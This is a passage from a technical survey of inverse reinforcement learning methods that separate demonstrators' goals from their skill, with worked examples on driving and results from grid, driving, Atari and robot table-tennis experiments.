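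It begins by computing the probability that trajectory $i$ had goal $j$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a|s)}{\sum_k \rho_k \prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} \pi_{\theta_k}(a|s)}$$

For the earlier trip, which had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005 under two equally common goals, this formula gives the same 80% and 20%. Weak evidence accumulates because the formula multiplies together the probabilities of all the actions in the trip. If each of 20 actions is only 10% more probable under one of two equally common goals, the whole trip is 6.7 times as probable under that goal. That goal therefore has an 87% probability given the trip.

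The algorithm then updates the shares and the rewards. Each goal's new share is the average of its probabilities over all the trajectories. If the log holds only one other trip, and that trip had the first goal with probability 10%, the first goal's new share is (0.8 + 0.1)/2, or 45%. The new reward weights for goal $j$ are the ones that maximize

$$\sum_i z_{ij} \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i} \log \pi_{\theta}(a|s)$$

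In the fit for the first goal, the 80% trip counts eight times as much as the 10% trip.

To find the weights, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the action values for the current weights, turn them into action probabilities with the Boltzmann model at $\beta = 0.5$, and adjust the weights slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. They replace the maximum in the usual formula for $Q$ with an average weighted by the choice probabilities, because these adjustments follow a gradient and the maximum is not differentiable everywhere. Each adjustment requires new action values, and each goal needs many adjustments per round, so the algorithm suits small environments better than a road network.

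Fitting rewards this way can make a chance choice look like a preference. In one of their examples, a demonstrator crosses a 5 × 5 grid by a shortest route that misses some puddles. There are many other shortest routes, and the demonstrator may have picked this one by chance. The fitted reward is still lower for puddles than for dry ground, because a dislike of puddles makes this route more probable than indifference does. Correcting the mistake takes more trajectories, including some through puddles.

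Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the full algorithm on a similar grid with 12 trajectories, five from a demonstrator who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They allowed five goals, and the algorithm produced two distinct policies and three copies. It gave one of the second demonstrator's trajectories a 30% probability of coming from the puddle avoider. This uncertainty was appropriate because the route fit either goal.

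For a harder test, they used a simulated three-lane highway with oncoming cars. One human subject acted four kinds of driver:

| Driver | Other cars | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids it |
| Student | Avoids them | Doesn't mind |
| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids it |
| Nasty | Hits every one | Doesn't mind |

The algorithm sorted the recordings by goal into up to six groups. It then received a new recording of the student and had to drive as the student would want, using a reward that weighted each goal by its probability. It earned more reward than a learner that used only the new recording, and more than a learner that pooled all the recordings, even though the pooling learner used the same data.

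This is good evidence that goals can be separated when only goals differ. One person acted all four drivers, so skill was presumably about the same throughout. The goals were also exaggerated, and the reward features included the things the four drivers disagreed on, collisions and driving off the road.

### Choosing the number of goals

In both experiments, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues set the number of goals by hand and set it too high. In the puddle grid they could see from the five policies that three were copies, but this gets harder with thousands of trips. The likelihood can't be used to choose the number either, because adding a goal never worsens the best possible fit.

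Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the number of goals grow with the data. They use a Dirichlet process mixture, a model with no upper limit on the number of groups. Statisticians often explain it as a restaurant where each new customer prefers crowded tables but sometimes starts an empty one. If there are $M$ trips, and $M_k$ of the others have goal $k$, the probabilities for the remaining trip before anyone looks at its actions are

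$$P(\text{goal } k) = \frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new goal}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

The user chooses $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and 12 other trips are split eight and four between two goals. The next trip has the larger group's goal with probability 8/13, the smaller group's with probability 4/13, and a new one with probability 1/13. The learner multiplies each of these by the trip's probability under that goal and normalizes. If the trip has probability 0.0001 under each existing goal and 0.004 under a newly drawn reward, the probability of a new goal is 77%.

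Choi and Kim's rewards are weighted sums of features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks instead, so that a reward can depend on combinations of features. In the better of its two versions, the learner computes the probability that each trip belongs to each existing goal or to a new one, then assigns the trip by drawing at random from those probabilities. It deletes any goal left without trips.

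They tested it in a grid whose squares each had one of two colors, with rewards that depended on how many neighboring squares shared a color. The number of true goals ranged from one to six. Versions that assumed a fixed number of goals, either two or five, did worse when the true number was higher or lower, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive. Assuming too many goals therefore did more harm than in the puddle grid, perhaps because it left fewer demonstrations for learning each reward.

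The adaptive method still depends on $\alpha$. With three true goals, Bighashdel and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. Lower values gave fewer goals and higher values gave more, and both hurt performance. The expected number of goals also grows with the size of the log. At $\alpha = 1$, before any actions are observed, it is about five for 100 trips and about ten for 10,000. Strong evidence can override this expectation, but the number of groups the method finds should not be treated as a simple count of the goals in a population.

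*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives every demonstration its own reward instead of using groups. It assumes that all the rewards come from one common distribution, which the learner also estimates. This suits a fleet whose drivers value speed over comfort to many different degrees. A short trip provides little evidence about its driver's reward, so the learner relies more on what is typical of the fleet.

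They tested this on small random environments with one 50-step demonstration per task. Their model produced better policies than one that assumed a shared reward, and its advantage grew as they added tasks, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse. But the learner doesn't identify groups, such as two kinds of driver. Someone has to find them in a long list of individual rewards.

### Avoiding a bad start

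LiMIIRL, a method by Snoswell and colleagues, groups trajectories before estimating any rewards, to keep expectation-maximization from starting with a bad guess. It adds up the features along each trajectory, such as kilometers of highway and kilometers of local street, and discounts the later ones. It then groups trajectories with similar totals using k-means, a standard procedure that sorts points around $K$ averages. It makes a first estimate of one reward from each group, and expectation-maximization proceeds as usual from those estimates.

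This works if different goals leave different totals. Snoswell and colleagues express the requirement with the feature totals $\phi(\tau)$. Most trajectories with a given goal must be "typical" of it, which means that for any two typical trajectories $\tau$ and $\tau'$ with that goal, and any trajectory $\tau''$ that the goal would not produce,

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\big(\phi(\tau') - \phi(\tau'')\big) \ge d$$

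for some margin $d > 0$. Typical trajectories must also lie close together compared with this margin. The rest may overlap with other groups, within limits. Finally, k-means must get most trajectories right, so that less than half of each group, a fraction $\delta$, is misplaced or atypical.

Under these conditions, they prove that the first round of expectation-maximization changes the group memberships by at most $2\delta$ on average, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. They call such a start "near-optimal", but they prove only that it is stable, and a wrong grouping can be stable too. The guarantee is useful because the conditions already assume that k-means is mostly right, and the theorem shows that the next step won't change its grouping much.

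The main test used a grid with lanes of three materials, such as water, dirt and grass. Each simulated demonstrator had the goal of crossing the grid on one material and received a large penalty for stepping on the others. The figures are averages over 100 random grids, and lower is better in every column. Reward error is the value lost by acting on the learned rewards instead of the true ones, when the two sets are paired to make that loss as small as possible.

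| Start | Rounds needed | Misfit to new data (negative log-likelihood) | Grouping error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| LiMIIRL | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True labels known | Not applicable | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

LiMIIRL did about as well as a learner that knew every demonstrator's goal. A random start nearly doubled the reward error but changed the fit to new data only slightly, within the uncertainty. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that many bad solutions look almost as likely as good ones. If they are right, the common practice of running the algorithm several times and keeping the most likely result may not exclude bad solutions.

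Snoswell and colleagues also applied LiMIIRL to real taxi trips in Porto, Portugal, on a map with 292,604 road segments, and estimated about three groups. The trips substantially violated the separation conditions. LiMIIRL still cut training time from about 198 minutes to 68, but it fit the data no better than a random start did and learned largely the same rewards.

Between 85% and 90% of the drivers appeared to prefer roads with higher speed limits. The other groups differed in the types of road and parts of the city they favored. Nobody recorded the drivers' goals, so the groups may not correspond to them. A preference for the eastern suburbs could reflect habit or where the passengers were going.

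### Separating behavior without learning rewards

All these methods infer a reward function for each group. Two papers from 2017 instead train a single policy that can switch between behaviors. Both build on GAIL, which trains two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's actions from the recorded ones, and the policy earns a reward whenever the discriminator mistakes its actions for recorded ones.

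Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, give the policy an extra input, a hidden code $c$ drawn at random. Without further encouragement, the policy can ignore the code and do the same thing whatever its value. A third network therefore tries to guess the code from the policy's behavior, and the policy earns more when the guess is right. Apart from a term that keeps the policy varied, its reward is

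$$\log D(s,a) + \lambda \log q(c|s,a)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the action came from the recordings, $q$ is the third network's probability for the true code, and $\lambda$ sets how much the code matters. To earn both parts, the policy has to behave differently for different codes while staying close to the recordings.

Li, Song and Ermon (2017) arrived at nearly the same method in *InfoGAIL* and tested it on 80 recordings of someone overtaking another car in a racing simulator, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Given a code with two values, the policy learned to pass on a different side for each. The third network also correctly identified the side for 81.9% of the recorded state-action pairs, compared with 55.4% for k-means and 90.8% for a network trained with the correct labels. Plain GAIL learned to pass on the right and then swing suddenly to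 the left, apparently to match the recordings of cars on that side.

Passing on the left and passing on the right are styles if both get the driver past equally well, but the code cannot identify them as styles. Hausman and colleagues separated something closer to goals. They mixed recordings of a simulated two-legged robot running forward, running backward and jumping, and one policy learned all three even though they had shuffled the individual state-action pairs.

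The number of behaviors that such a policy learns depends heavily on the code. When a simulated arm had four targets, a policy with a four-valued code learned to reach all of them. With a continuous code, which does not require the user to choose the number of values, it learned to reach only two. Hausman and colleagues also tried a two-valued code on a task with one target, which the demonstrator had always reached in the same way. They first thinned out the recordings to make it easier for the policy to vary. The policy learned two different ways of reaching the target because it was rewarded for distinguishable behavior. Two code values that produce different behavior therefore do not prove that the demonstrators had two goals, or even two styles.

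The learner has no separate reward that it could use to plan a route through an unfamiliar town. The code values also come without explanations, so a person has to watch the policy to see what each one does. Li and colleagues list "levels of expertise" among the hidden factors that make demonstrations vary, so one value could simply stand for bad driving.

Since the code is random, it also may not match the driver the policy is supposed to imitate. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a later version, Burn-InfoGAIL, for cases where the policy takes over partway through a recorded trip. Burn-InfoGAIL infers the code from the part the human has already driven.

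### Goals that switch partway through

Suppose a driver's goal changes halfway through a trip of 40 actions. Each of the first 20 actions is 1.3 times as probable under a hurried goal as under a calm one, and each of the last 20 is 1.3 times as probable under the calm goal. The evidence cancels out, so the algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gives the two goals equal weight for the whole trip, although neither goal describes all of it.

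The actions are $1.3^{20}$, or about 190, times as probable if the driver switches goals in the middle as they are under either goal alone. If drivers switch with probability 1% at each step, the switch is about twice as probable as staying with one particular goal throughout. With only ten actions on each side, the factor falls to about 14, and the learner would need better evidence to infer a switch.

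*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) divided the recorded observations into smaller groups and explained each with a simple reward. More recent work applies the idea to data with many more features. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) studies students who decide how to work through each problem in a computer tutoring system. The simpler of its two methods, EM-EDM, alternates like the algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues but fits each group's policy from the recordings alone, without a simulator or a table of transition probabilities. With as few as 24 demonstrations, it predicted students' decisions better than four other imitation methods and two policies from deep reinforcement learning.

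Yang and colleagues introduced THEMES in 2025 to allow for switching within a trajectory. It cuts each trajectory into stretches with a consistent pattern, groups the stretches with EM-EDM, and uses the learned rewards to improve the cuts. Islam reports that it beat methods with and without switching on one educational dataset and three clinical ones.

These comparisons show that several policies describe the recorded decisions better than one. They are weaker evidence that anyone's goal changed, because the datasets contain no record of goals. A doctor who changes the treatment as a patient gets worse may have wanted the same thing all along, and so may the van driver who hurries until the last parcel is delivered. A single reward function that values speed while any parcels remain can explain the driver's whole trip if the state includes the number of parcels left. Without that number,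 the learner needs two goals to explain the same driving.

### One goal that looks like two

All of these explanations become unreliable when skill varies too. In the Boltzmann model, the choice between two actions depends only on $\beta$ times the difference in their values. Suppose two van drivers both value stopping at an amber light 1 unit more than speeding through. The driver with a precision $\beta$ of 2 stops 88% of the time, while the driver with a precision of 0.5 stops 62% of the time.

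Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fix $\beta$ at 0.5. With that setting, the model can reproduce the first driver's choices only if the value difference is 4, because 0.5 × 4 = 2. Its estimate for the second driver is 1, which is correct. The first driver therefore seems to care four times as much about stopping, although the two drivers want the same thing.

A longer log makes this worse. Over 50 amber lights, the first driver stops about 44 times and the second about 31 times, so a clustering algorithm can easily separate them and will infer two goals. A method that chooses the number of goals itself tends to add a second one for the same reason.

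In this simple case, someone inspecting the results could catch the error. Multiplying every reward by four and dividing $\beta$ by four leaves every action probability unchanged, so the two sets of reward weights should be multiples of each other, and by the definition above they describe one goal. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf instead prevent the error by requiring each reward function's values to add up to 1, so that scaling up the rewards cannot substitute for higher precision, and by letting precision vary between demonstrations.

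Neither remedy works for mistakes that follow a pattern, such as braking late at every junction. Rescaling a reward for smooth driving cannot make late braking the most probable choice. If the features include how hard the van brakes, the learner will instead classify the drivers who brake late as a separate group who like to stop hard.

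## Models that estimate skill and goal together

Joint models give each demonstrator a personal reward as well as a personal level of skill.

In the simplest version, demonstrator $i$ pursues the sum of a shared reward $r$ and a personal part, the reward bias $\epsilon_i$, and chooses actions with precision $\beta_i$:

$$\pi_i(a|s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\,Q_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

$Q_{r+\epsilon_i}$ is the action value under the demonstrator's own reward. Suppose the shared reward again makes stopping at an amber light worth 1 unit more than speeding through. A driver with no bias and a precision of 2 then stops 88% of the time. A driver with the same precision and a bias that lowers the value of stopping by 2 units stops 12% of the time. A driver with no bias and a precision of 0.1 stops 52% of the time.

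The model can also give the two people who always chose $a_2$ a bias toward it and a high precision, which raises the log-likelihood from ILEED's −2.77 to as close to 0 as we like. But a model with a separate bias for each person can fit almost anything, so a good fit is weak evidence that the biases are real.

Fixing parts of the model gives simpler methods. With no biases and a precision of 1 for everyone, the model becomes ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on pooled data. Demonstrators differ only in skill if precision varies and the biases stay at zero, and only in goals if the biases vary and everyone has the same precision. The clustering algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues is a version of the goals-only case, with a limited number of distinct rewards and no part shared among them.

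In the equation, $\epsilon_i$ can represent either a mistake or a preference. A driver who brakes late at every junction gets a bias toward late braking whether the habit is an error or a choice. A learner that only has to drive well by the shared reward can ignore the difference, but a system meant to assist this driver can't, because it has to either correct the habit or respect it.

### IRLEED and the biased demonstrator

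Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, turned this model into a method called IRLEED. They treat the bias as a demonstrator's error in judging the true reward. They describe ILEED as the special case that has no biases and does not model how actions change the environment. ILEED fits this description only loosely, because its uniformly random mistakes do not follow the Boltzmann model.

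In the basic version of IRLEED, the shared reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and demonstrator $i$ has its own weights, $\theta+\epsilon_i$. IRLEED uses a soft $Q$, which replaces the maximum over future actions with a smooth approximation.

The learner starts with guesses for all the parameters and works out the policy they imply for each driver. It predicts how much of each feature this policy would produce, such as kilometers of highway, and subtracts the prediction from the amount in the driver's recordings. If $g_i$ is the resulting list of gaps, the three updates are proportional to

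$$\Delta\epsilon_i:\ \beta_i\,g_i \qquad\quad \Delta\theta:\ \sum_i \beta_i\,g_i \qquad\quad \Delta\beta_i:\ (\theta+\epsilon_i)\cdot g_i$$

The bias update fits each driver's model more closely to that driver's behavior. If someone uses the highway more than predicted, their personal weight on highways rises. The update to the shared weights multiplies each driver's gap between actual and predicted use by their precision, then adds the results. Suppose three drivers have highway gaps of +2, +1 and −4 kilometers and precisions of 2, 1 and 0.1. The sum is 4 + 1 − 0.4 = 4.6, so the shared weight on highways rises. It rises even though the gaps themselves add up to −1, because the third driver's low precision gives their large gap little influence.

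The precision update depends on whether each driver does better or worse than predicted, judged by that driver's own standards. If all three seem to value a highway kilometer at 0.5, the first driver's recordings are worth 1 unit more than predicted, so that driver's precision goes up. The third driver's recordings are worth 2 units less than predicted, so that driver's precision goes down.

These updates allow the learner to set the shared reward to zero and explain each driver entirely by personal bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalize large biases in the version they use for harder tasks. If the penalty is on squared biases and the drivers' total rewards stay fixed, the shared reward with the smallest penalty is the average of those rewards. This average is sensible if the drivers are making independent errors about one true goal. But if half of them want to avoid a road and half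 want to use it, the average is indifferent to the road and fits none of the drivers.

### How well IRLEED works

The first test used a small grid world with five simulated demonstrators per dataset. Beliaev and Pedarsani tried 121 combinations of precision and bias, with 100 runs of each. IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage grew as the biases got larger, especially when the demonstrators were precise. In one example, biased demonstrators visited the top left corner too often. The standard method overestimated the reward there, and IRLEED removed most of this error.

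The simulation matched IRLEED's assumptions closely. It drew each bias at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out. The average of five independent biases of similar size is typically about 45% as large as one of them. Real drivers may be biased in the same direction, for instance toward haste because they all have tight delivery schedules. IRLEED would then attribute much of that haste to the shared goal.

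For harder tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined IRLEED with IQ, a method that learns a single $Q$ function to represent both the reward and the policy, and added each bias to the action values instead of the reward. The table shows results for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, when the learner had only recordings and could not practice. Each dataset came from three simulated demonstrators. A score of 1 equals the best demonstrator's return.

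| Demonstrators' precision | Demonstrators' biases | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Present | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Low | None | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| High | Present | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| High | None | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

ILEED beat the best demonstrator when the mistakes were mostly random but fell well short of the best one when demonstrators were biased. This supports modeling bias separately. ILEED did much better on the easier Cartpole task, where the learner balances a pole on a cart, and tied with IRLEED at 1.05 when demonstrators were precise but biased.

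The scores are relative to the best demonstrator's average return, which was much lower in the bad datasets. It was 171 in the dataset with low precision and biases, compared with 277 in the clean one. A score of 1.34 there therefore corresponds to a return of about 229, still below what any of the methods achieved with clean data.

The Atari test used human recordings. Beliaev and Pedarsani mixed play from a trained program with play from skilled people in Space Invaders and Qbert:

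| Game and training data | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, program only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and people | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, program only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, program and people | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Adding the human data barely changed IQ's scores but raised IRLEED's by 18% in Space Invaders and 16% in Qbert. Scores varied little enough across the five training runs that these gains are probably real.

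It is less clear that they came from estimating skill or goals. The human recordings were screenshots from web browsers, and their colors and frame rate differed from the simulator's. All three methods did terribly when trained on the human data alone, which Beliaev and Pedarsani blame on this mismatch. A separate $\epsilon_i$ for the human source could have helped by accounting for the difference in recording, which is unrelated to the players' goals. The data also had only two sources, so the learner did not have to distinguish one human player from another.

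In a final test, the learner received one recording each from a good, a mediocre and a very bad policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. IRLEED performed better than IQ on this mixture, but worse than it did when given only the good recording.

Only the gridworld experiment tested whether IRLEED had learned the right reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that it will, because its shared reward is not unique. The other experiments show that adding a bias for each demonstrator can produce better policies, but not that these biases describe the demonstrators' goals.

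### Keeping the personal part

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) present Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), which learns each demonstrator's personal strategy, in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*. They assume that experts all do the same task well but prefer different ways of doing it. For example, two table-tennis players may both want to return the ball, one with topspin and the other with a slice.

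MSRD gives strategy $i$ the reward

$$r_i(s,a) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \alpha_i\,\tilde r_i(s,a)$$

where $\tilde r_i$ rewards that strategy alone and the user chooses the weight $\alpha_i$. Neural networks represent both parts. The learner trains them with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains a reward function that can be kept after training. A policy for each strategy tries to produce movements that the discriminator can't distinguish from the recordings.

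A penalty on the strategy rewards moves what the strategies share into the task reward. Suppose two ways of balancing a pendulum both need a reward of 5 for staying near upright, and one needs another 1 for leaning left while the other needs another 1 for leaning right. The penalty applies to the 5 twice if it is in both strategy rewards and not at all if it is in the task reward, so the strategy rewards keep only the preferences for leaning left or right.

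MSRD has no precision parameter for each person and assumes that every demonstration is nearly optimal at the shared task, so it is not a full joint model of skill and goals. It also requires a label for the strategy shown in each demonstration. A strategy label differs from an identity label because one person can demonstrate several strategies and different people can use the same one.

Chen and colleagues tested MSRD in simulation on 20 ways of balancing a pendulum and two ways of moving Hopper, hopping and crawling. They measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on trajectories of varying quality, where 1 means a perfect linear match.

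| Reward being estimated | AIRL | MSRD |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, shared task | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| Hopper, shared task | 0.89 | 0.943 |
| Pendulum, strategies (average) | 0.635 | 0.779 |
| Hopper, hopping strategy | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Hopper, crawling strategy | 0.82 | 0.93 |

AIRL estimated the shared task reward from all the demonstrations together, and its estimate mixed in the preferences of some strategies. It estimated each strategy's reward from that strategy's demonstrations alone, so MSRD's better scores on the strategies suggest that other people's demonstrations can help identify a personal preference. The evidence for this is weaker, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.043 for the pendulum strategies. The simulated demonstrators also pursued the sum of a task reward and a diversity reward, which is the form MSRD assumes.

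In the table-tennis study, ten graduate students guided a robot arm by hand to hit incoming balls. Each student demonstrated forehand and backhand versions of the push, slice and topspin strokes. Chen and colleagues kept only recordings in which the ball landed on the opponent's side and the stroke resembled the assigned one. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls fed to it. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%.

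To check the task reward, the researchers edited successful recordings so that the player appeared to have failed to return the ball. The average reward fell from 1.476 to 1.284, so the learned reward was sensitive to success. But the researchers had removed failed attempts and told people which stroke to play, which left little variation in skill and no uncertainty about strategy.

### Finding the strategies without labels

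*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) presents FLAIR, MSRD's successor, which does not use strategy labels. FLAIR is designed for robots that receive demonstrations one at a time, perhaps from a series of users.

When a demonstration arrives, FLAIR first tries to reproduce it by blending policies it has already learned. The blend's action at each moment is a weighted average of the actions those policies would take. A push in table tennis, for example, might be a blend of topspin and slice. FLAIR tries random sets of weights and keeps the set that produces the movement closest to the demonstration. If the match is good enough, FLAIR stores the weights. Otherwise it trains a new policy and adds that policy to the collection if it matches the demonstration better than the blend.

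The weights also help train the strategy rewards. If a demonstration is 30% topspin, its probability under the topspin reward should be 0.3 times the probability of the demonstration that introduced topspin.

FLAIR needs no identity labels, but the user must set the threshold for a good match, and the robot must be able to try out its policies in the environment. The early demonstrations also need to be varied, because FLAIR uses the policies and task reward learned from them to model later ones. Like MSRD, FLAIR does not estimate skill. It is designed to match each demonstration, so a clumsy stroke could become a new strategy.

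With ten demonstrations in each of three simulated tasks, FLAIR learned better policies than AIRL or MSRD. Blending existing policies took 78% fewer practice episodes than learning a new one. FLAIR's learned task reward correlated strongly with the true reward on the pendulum task (0.953), but only moderately on Lunar Lander (0.614) and a walking task (0.582).

Chen and colleagues also tested FLAIR on 100 demonstrations per task, generated from five policies and 95 random blends of those policies. FLAIR found 17 strategies for the pendulum, 10 for Lunar Lander and 6 for walking. Chen and colleagues present these as a compact set, which they are compared with 100 demonstrations, but five policies would have been enough. The number of strategies FLAIR finds is therefore not a reliable count of the strategies behind the data.

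In a test with people, the researchers first taught a robot four table-tennis strokes, then asked 28 participants to demonstrate their preferred stroke five times. The participants watched the robot play and rated it. FLAIR's best blend scored 66.9 for doing the task, compared with 56.6 for a policy learned from scratch. For matching the participant's style, the blend scored 96.6 and the policy learned from scratch scored 90.0. Both differences were statistically significant. These results support blending as a way to personalize a robot, but the researchers supplied the four basic strokes, so FLAIR did not have to discover them.

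### Inferring one person's skill and goal

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) considers a robot watching a single person. The robot has no other people to compare that person with, so it has to judge skill by how consistently the person's actions serve a goal it must also infer.

The simpler method lists possible pairs of goal and skill level and gives each pair a probability. After each recording, the robot multiplies each pair's probability by how likely the recorded actions are given that pair, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

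Suppose a driver stops at four of five amber lights. The driver wants either to stop or to speed through, with a value difference of 1, and has a precision of either 2 or 0.1. If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, the probabilities after five lights are:

| Driver's goal | Precision 2 | Precision 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 53% | 27% |
| Speed through | 0.1% | 20% |

The probability that the driver wants to stop is about 80%. A robot that assumed a precision of 2 from the start would put it at 99.8%. A learner that assumes too much skill becomes overconfident about the goal, because it treats lucky or careless choices as evidence of what the person wants.

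Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested this with simulated people steering a robot across five randomly generated maps. Each person put different weights on five considerations, such as keeping the route short and staying out of restricted areas. In each of 300 cases, the learner received 20 trips and estimated either both skill and goal, or just one with the other fixed at a wrong value.

Joint estimation was better both ways. When the learner assumed the wrong skill level, the errors in how its estimated goal valued situations were about 100 times as large as with joint estimation. But the comparison was deliberately harsh. For example, the learner assumed an expert was a novice or of medium skill. A reasonable guess about skill would presumably cause smaller errors.

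About five trips were enough to put most people in the right skill group, while inferring their goals took about 15. The learner could identify very unskilled people but could not reliably distinguish degrees of low skill, because near-random actions look much the same.

The candidate goals also made the problem easier. They differed only in how strongly a person cared about each rule, so nobody could want to enter a restricted area. A person who kept entering one had to be either unskilled or fairly indifferent to the rule. Even so, the average error in estimated skill tripled when the true goal and skill level were missing from the list of candidates. A slower method that searches over a continuous range was more accurate in these cases.

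### Short horizons and limited thinking

Precision does not explain why people overlook something, such as the queue of traffic around the next bend.

Demonstrators with the same goal may act differently because some give less weight to the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but each have their own discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose two experts can each take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 5 in four steps. For an expert with $\gamma = 0.5$, the later reward is worth only 0.31 now, so they take the smaller one. For an expert with $\gamma = 0.9$, it is worth 3.28, so they wait. A learner that assumed the same discount factor for both would wrongly infer that they had different reward functions.

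Yao and colleagues developed two algorithms that search for one reward shared by all experts and a separate discount factor for each. One assumes that experts always take the best action given their discount factor, and the other allows some randomness. Both start from each expert's policy, so they require behavior labeled by expert.

The tests used three small environments, each with three experts. In one, the experts chose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. In another, they could take a risk near a cliff. The algorithms recovered the order of the experts' discount factors but not always their values. In one case the estimates were about 0, 0.35 and 1, which is enough to rank the experts by how far ahead they planned. The learned rewards mostly transferred well to similar tasks, but the experiments used no human data.

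A short horizon can reflect a deliberate choice as well as a lack of skill. Yao and colleagues give the example of intensive-care teams that differ in how aggressively they take patients off ventilators, and interpret the more aggressive approach as a smaller discount factor. That approach might reflect poor foresight, or a considered judgment that getting a patient breathing unaided is urgent.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead limits how much a person can work out before acting. In the opening example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. If the route to the orange star is harder to work out, the agent goes to the blue star, even though the orange one is no further away. Lower precision can't explain this, because the values of the two routes have not changed. But an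 agent that can look only a few moves ahead will miss the orange star.

In their model, the person draws a budget $b$ at each step from a personal distribution $p_i(b)$ and searches until it runs out. The probability of an action is then

$$\pi_i(a|s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\,\pi_b(a|s)$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy of someone who searches with budget $b$. Trying every possible budget sounds expensive, but a search 20 moves deep has to pass through depths 1 to 19 anyway. The learner can save the answer at each depth and get all 20 for about the cost of the deepest one.

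Jacob and colleagues tested the model in mazes with five simulated agents, which looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. It recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model was a weak baseline, since guessing at random among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the estimated rewards, because the budgets were nearly correct. The model therefore estimated skill more accurately than goals, even on data it had generated.

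They also applied the approach to human data from chess and a game in which one player describes a color for another to pick out. The model predicted behavior at least as well as Boltzmann models, and its estimated budgets correlated with measures of player skill. In the color game, they sorted pairs of players into six groups by how often they won, so the learner again had information about who was acting.

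Limited search could also explain why the driver brakes late at every junction. The driver may value a smooth stop as much as anyone else but look only one car ahead. IRLEED would need a bias toward late braking to fit the same recordings. The two explanations lead to different predictions when stops are easier to anticipate. If the traffic light has a countdown, for example, a driver with limited foresight should brake earlier, but one who likes braking late should not.

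### What the methods need and what they estimate

IRLEED can estimate each person's bias and precision only if each recording is labeled with the demonstrator's identity. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model doesn't need these labels, but it estimates each reward and precision from only one recording.

In the table, "incompatible goals" means that the method can represent people whose rewards favor opposite actions without treating one group as incompetent.

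| Method | Needs identity labels? | Estimates skill? | Estimates goals? | Allows incompatible goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILEED | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clustering by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | No | Yes, per demonstration | Yes, per demonstration | Yes |
| IRLEED | Yes | Yes | Yes, as shared reward plus bias | In part: it represents them but learns one shared reward to act on |
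| MSRD | No, but needs strategy labels | No | Yes, shared task and strategies | No |
| FLAIR | No | No | Yes, shared task and strategies | No |
| Carreno-Medrano and colleagues | Yes, studies one known person | Yes | Yes | Only if the candidate goals include them |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as planning horizon | Shared goal only | No |
| Jacob and colleagues | Yes, for a person or group | Yes, as search budget | Shared goal only | No |

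## When the groups in the data can be recovered

A learner that fits a mixture always returns some set of groups, but a very different set may fit the data just as well. Data from more people can sometimes show which set is right, but it doesn't help when the log omits essential information. A mixture is identifiable if unlimited data would uniquely determine its policies and the share of people in each group. A mixture must be identifiable before it is useful to ask what the people in each group want.

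### Two populations with the same average

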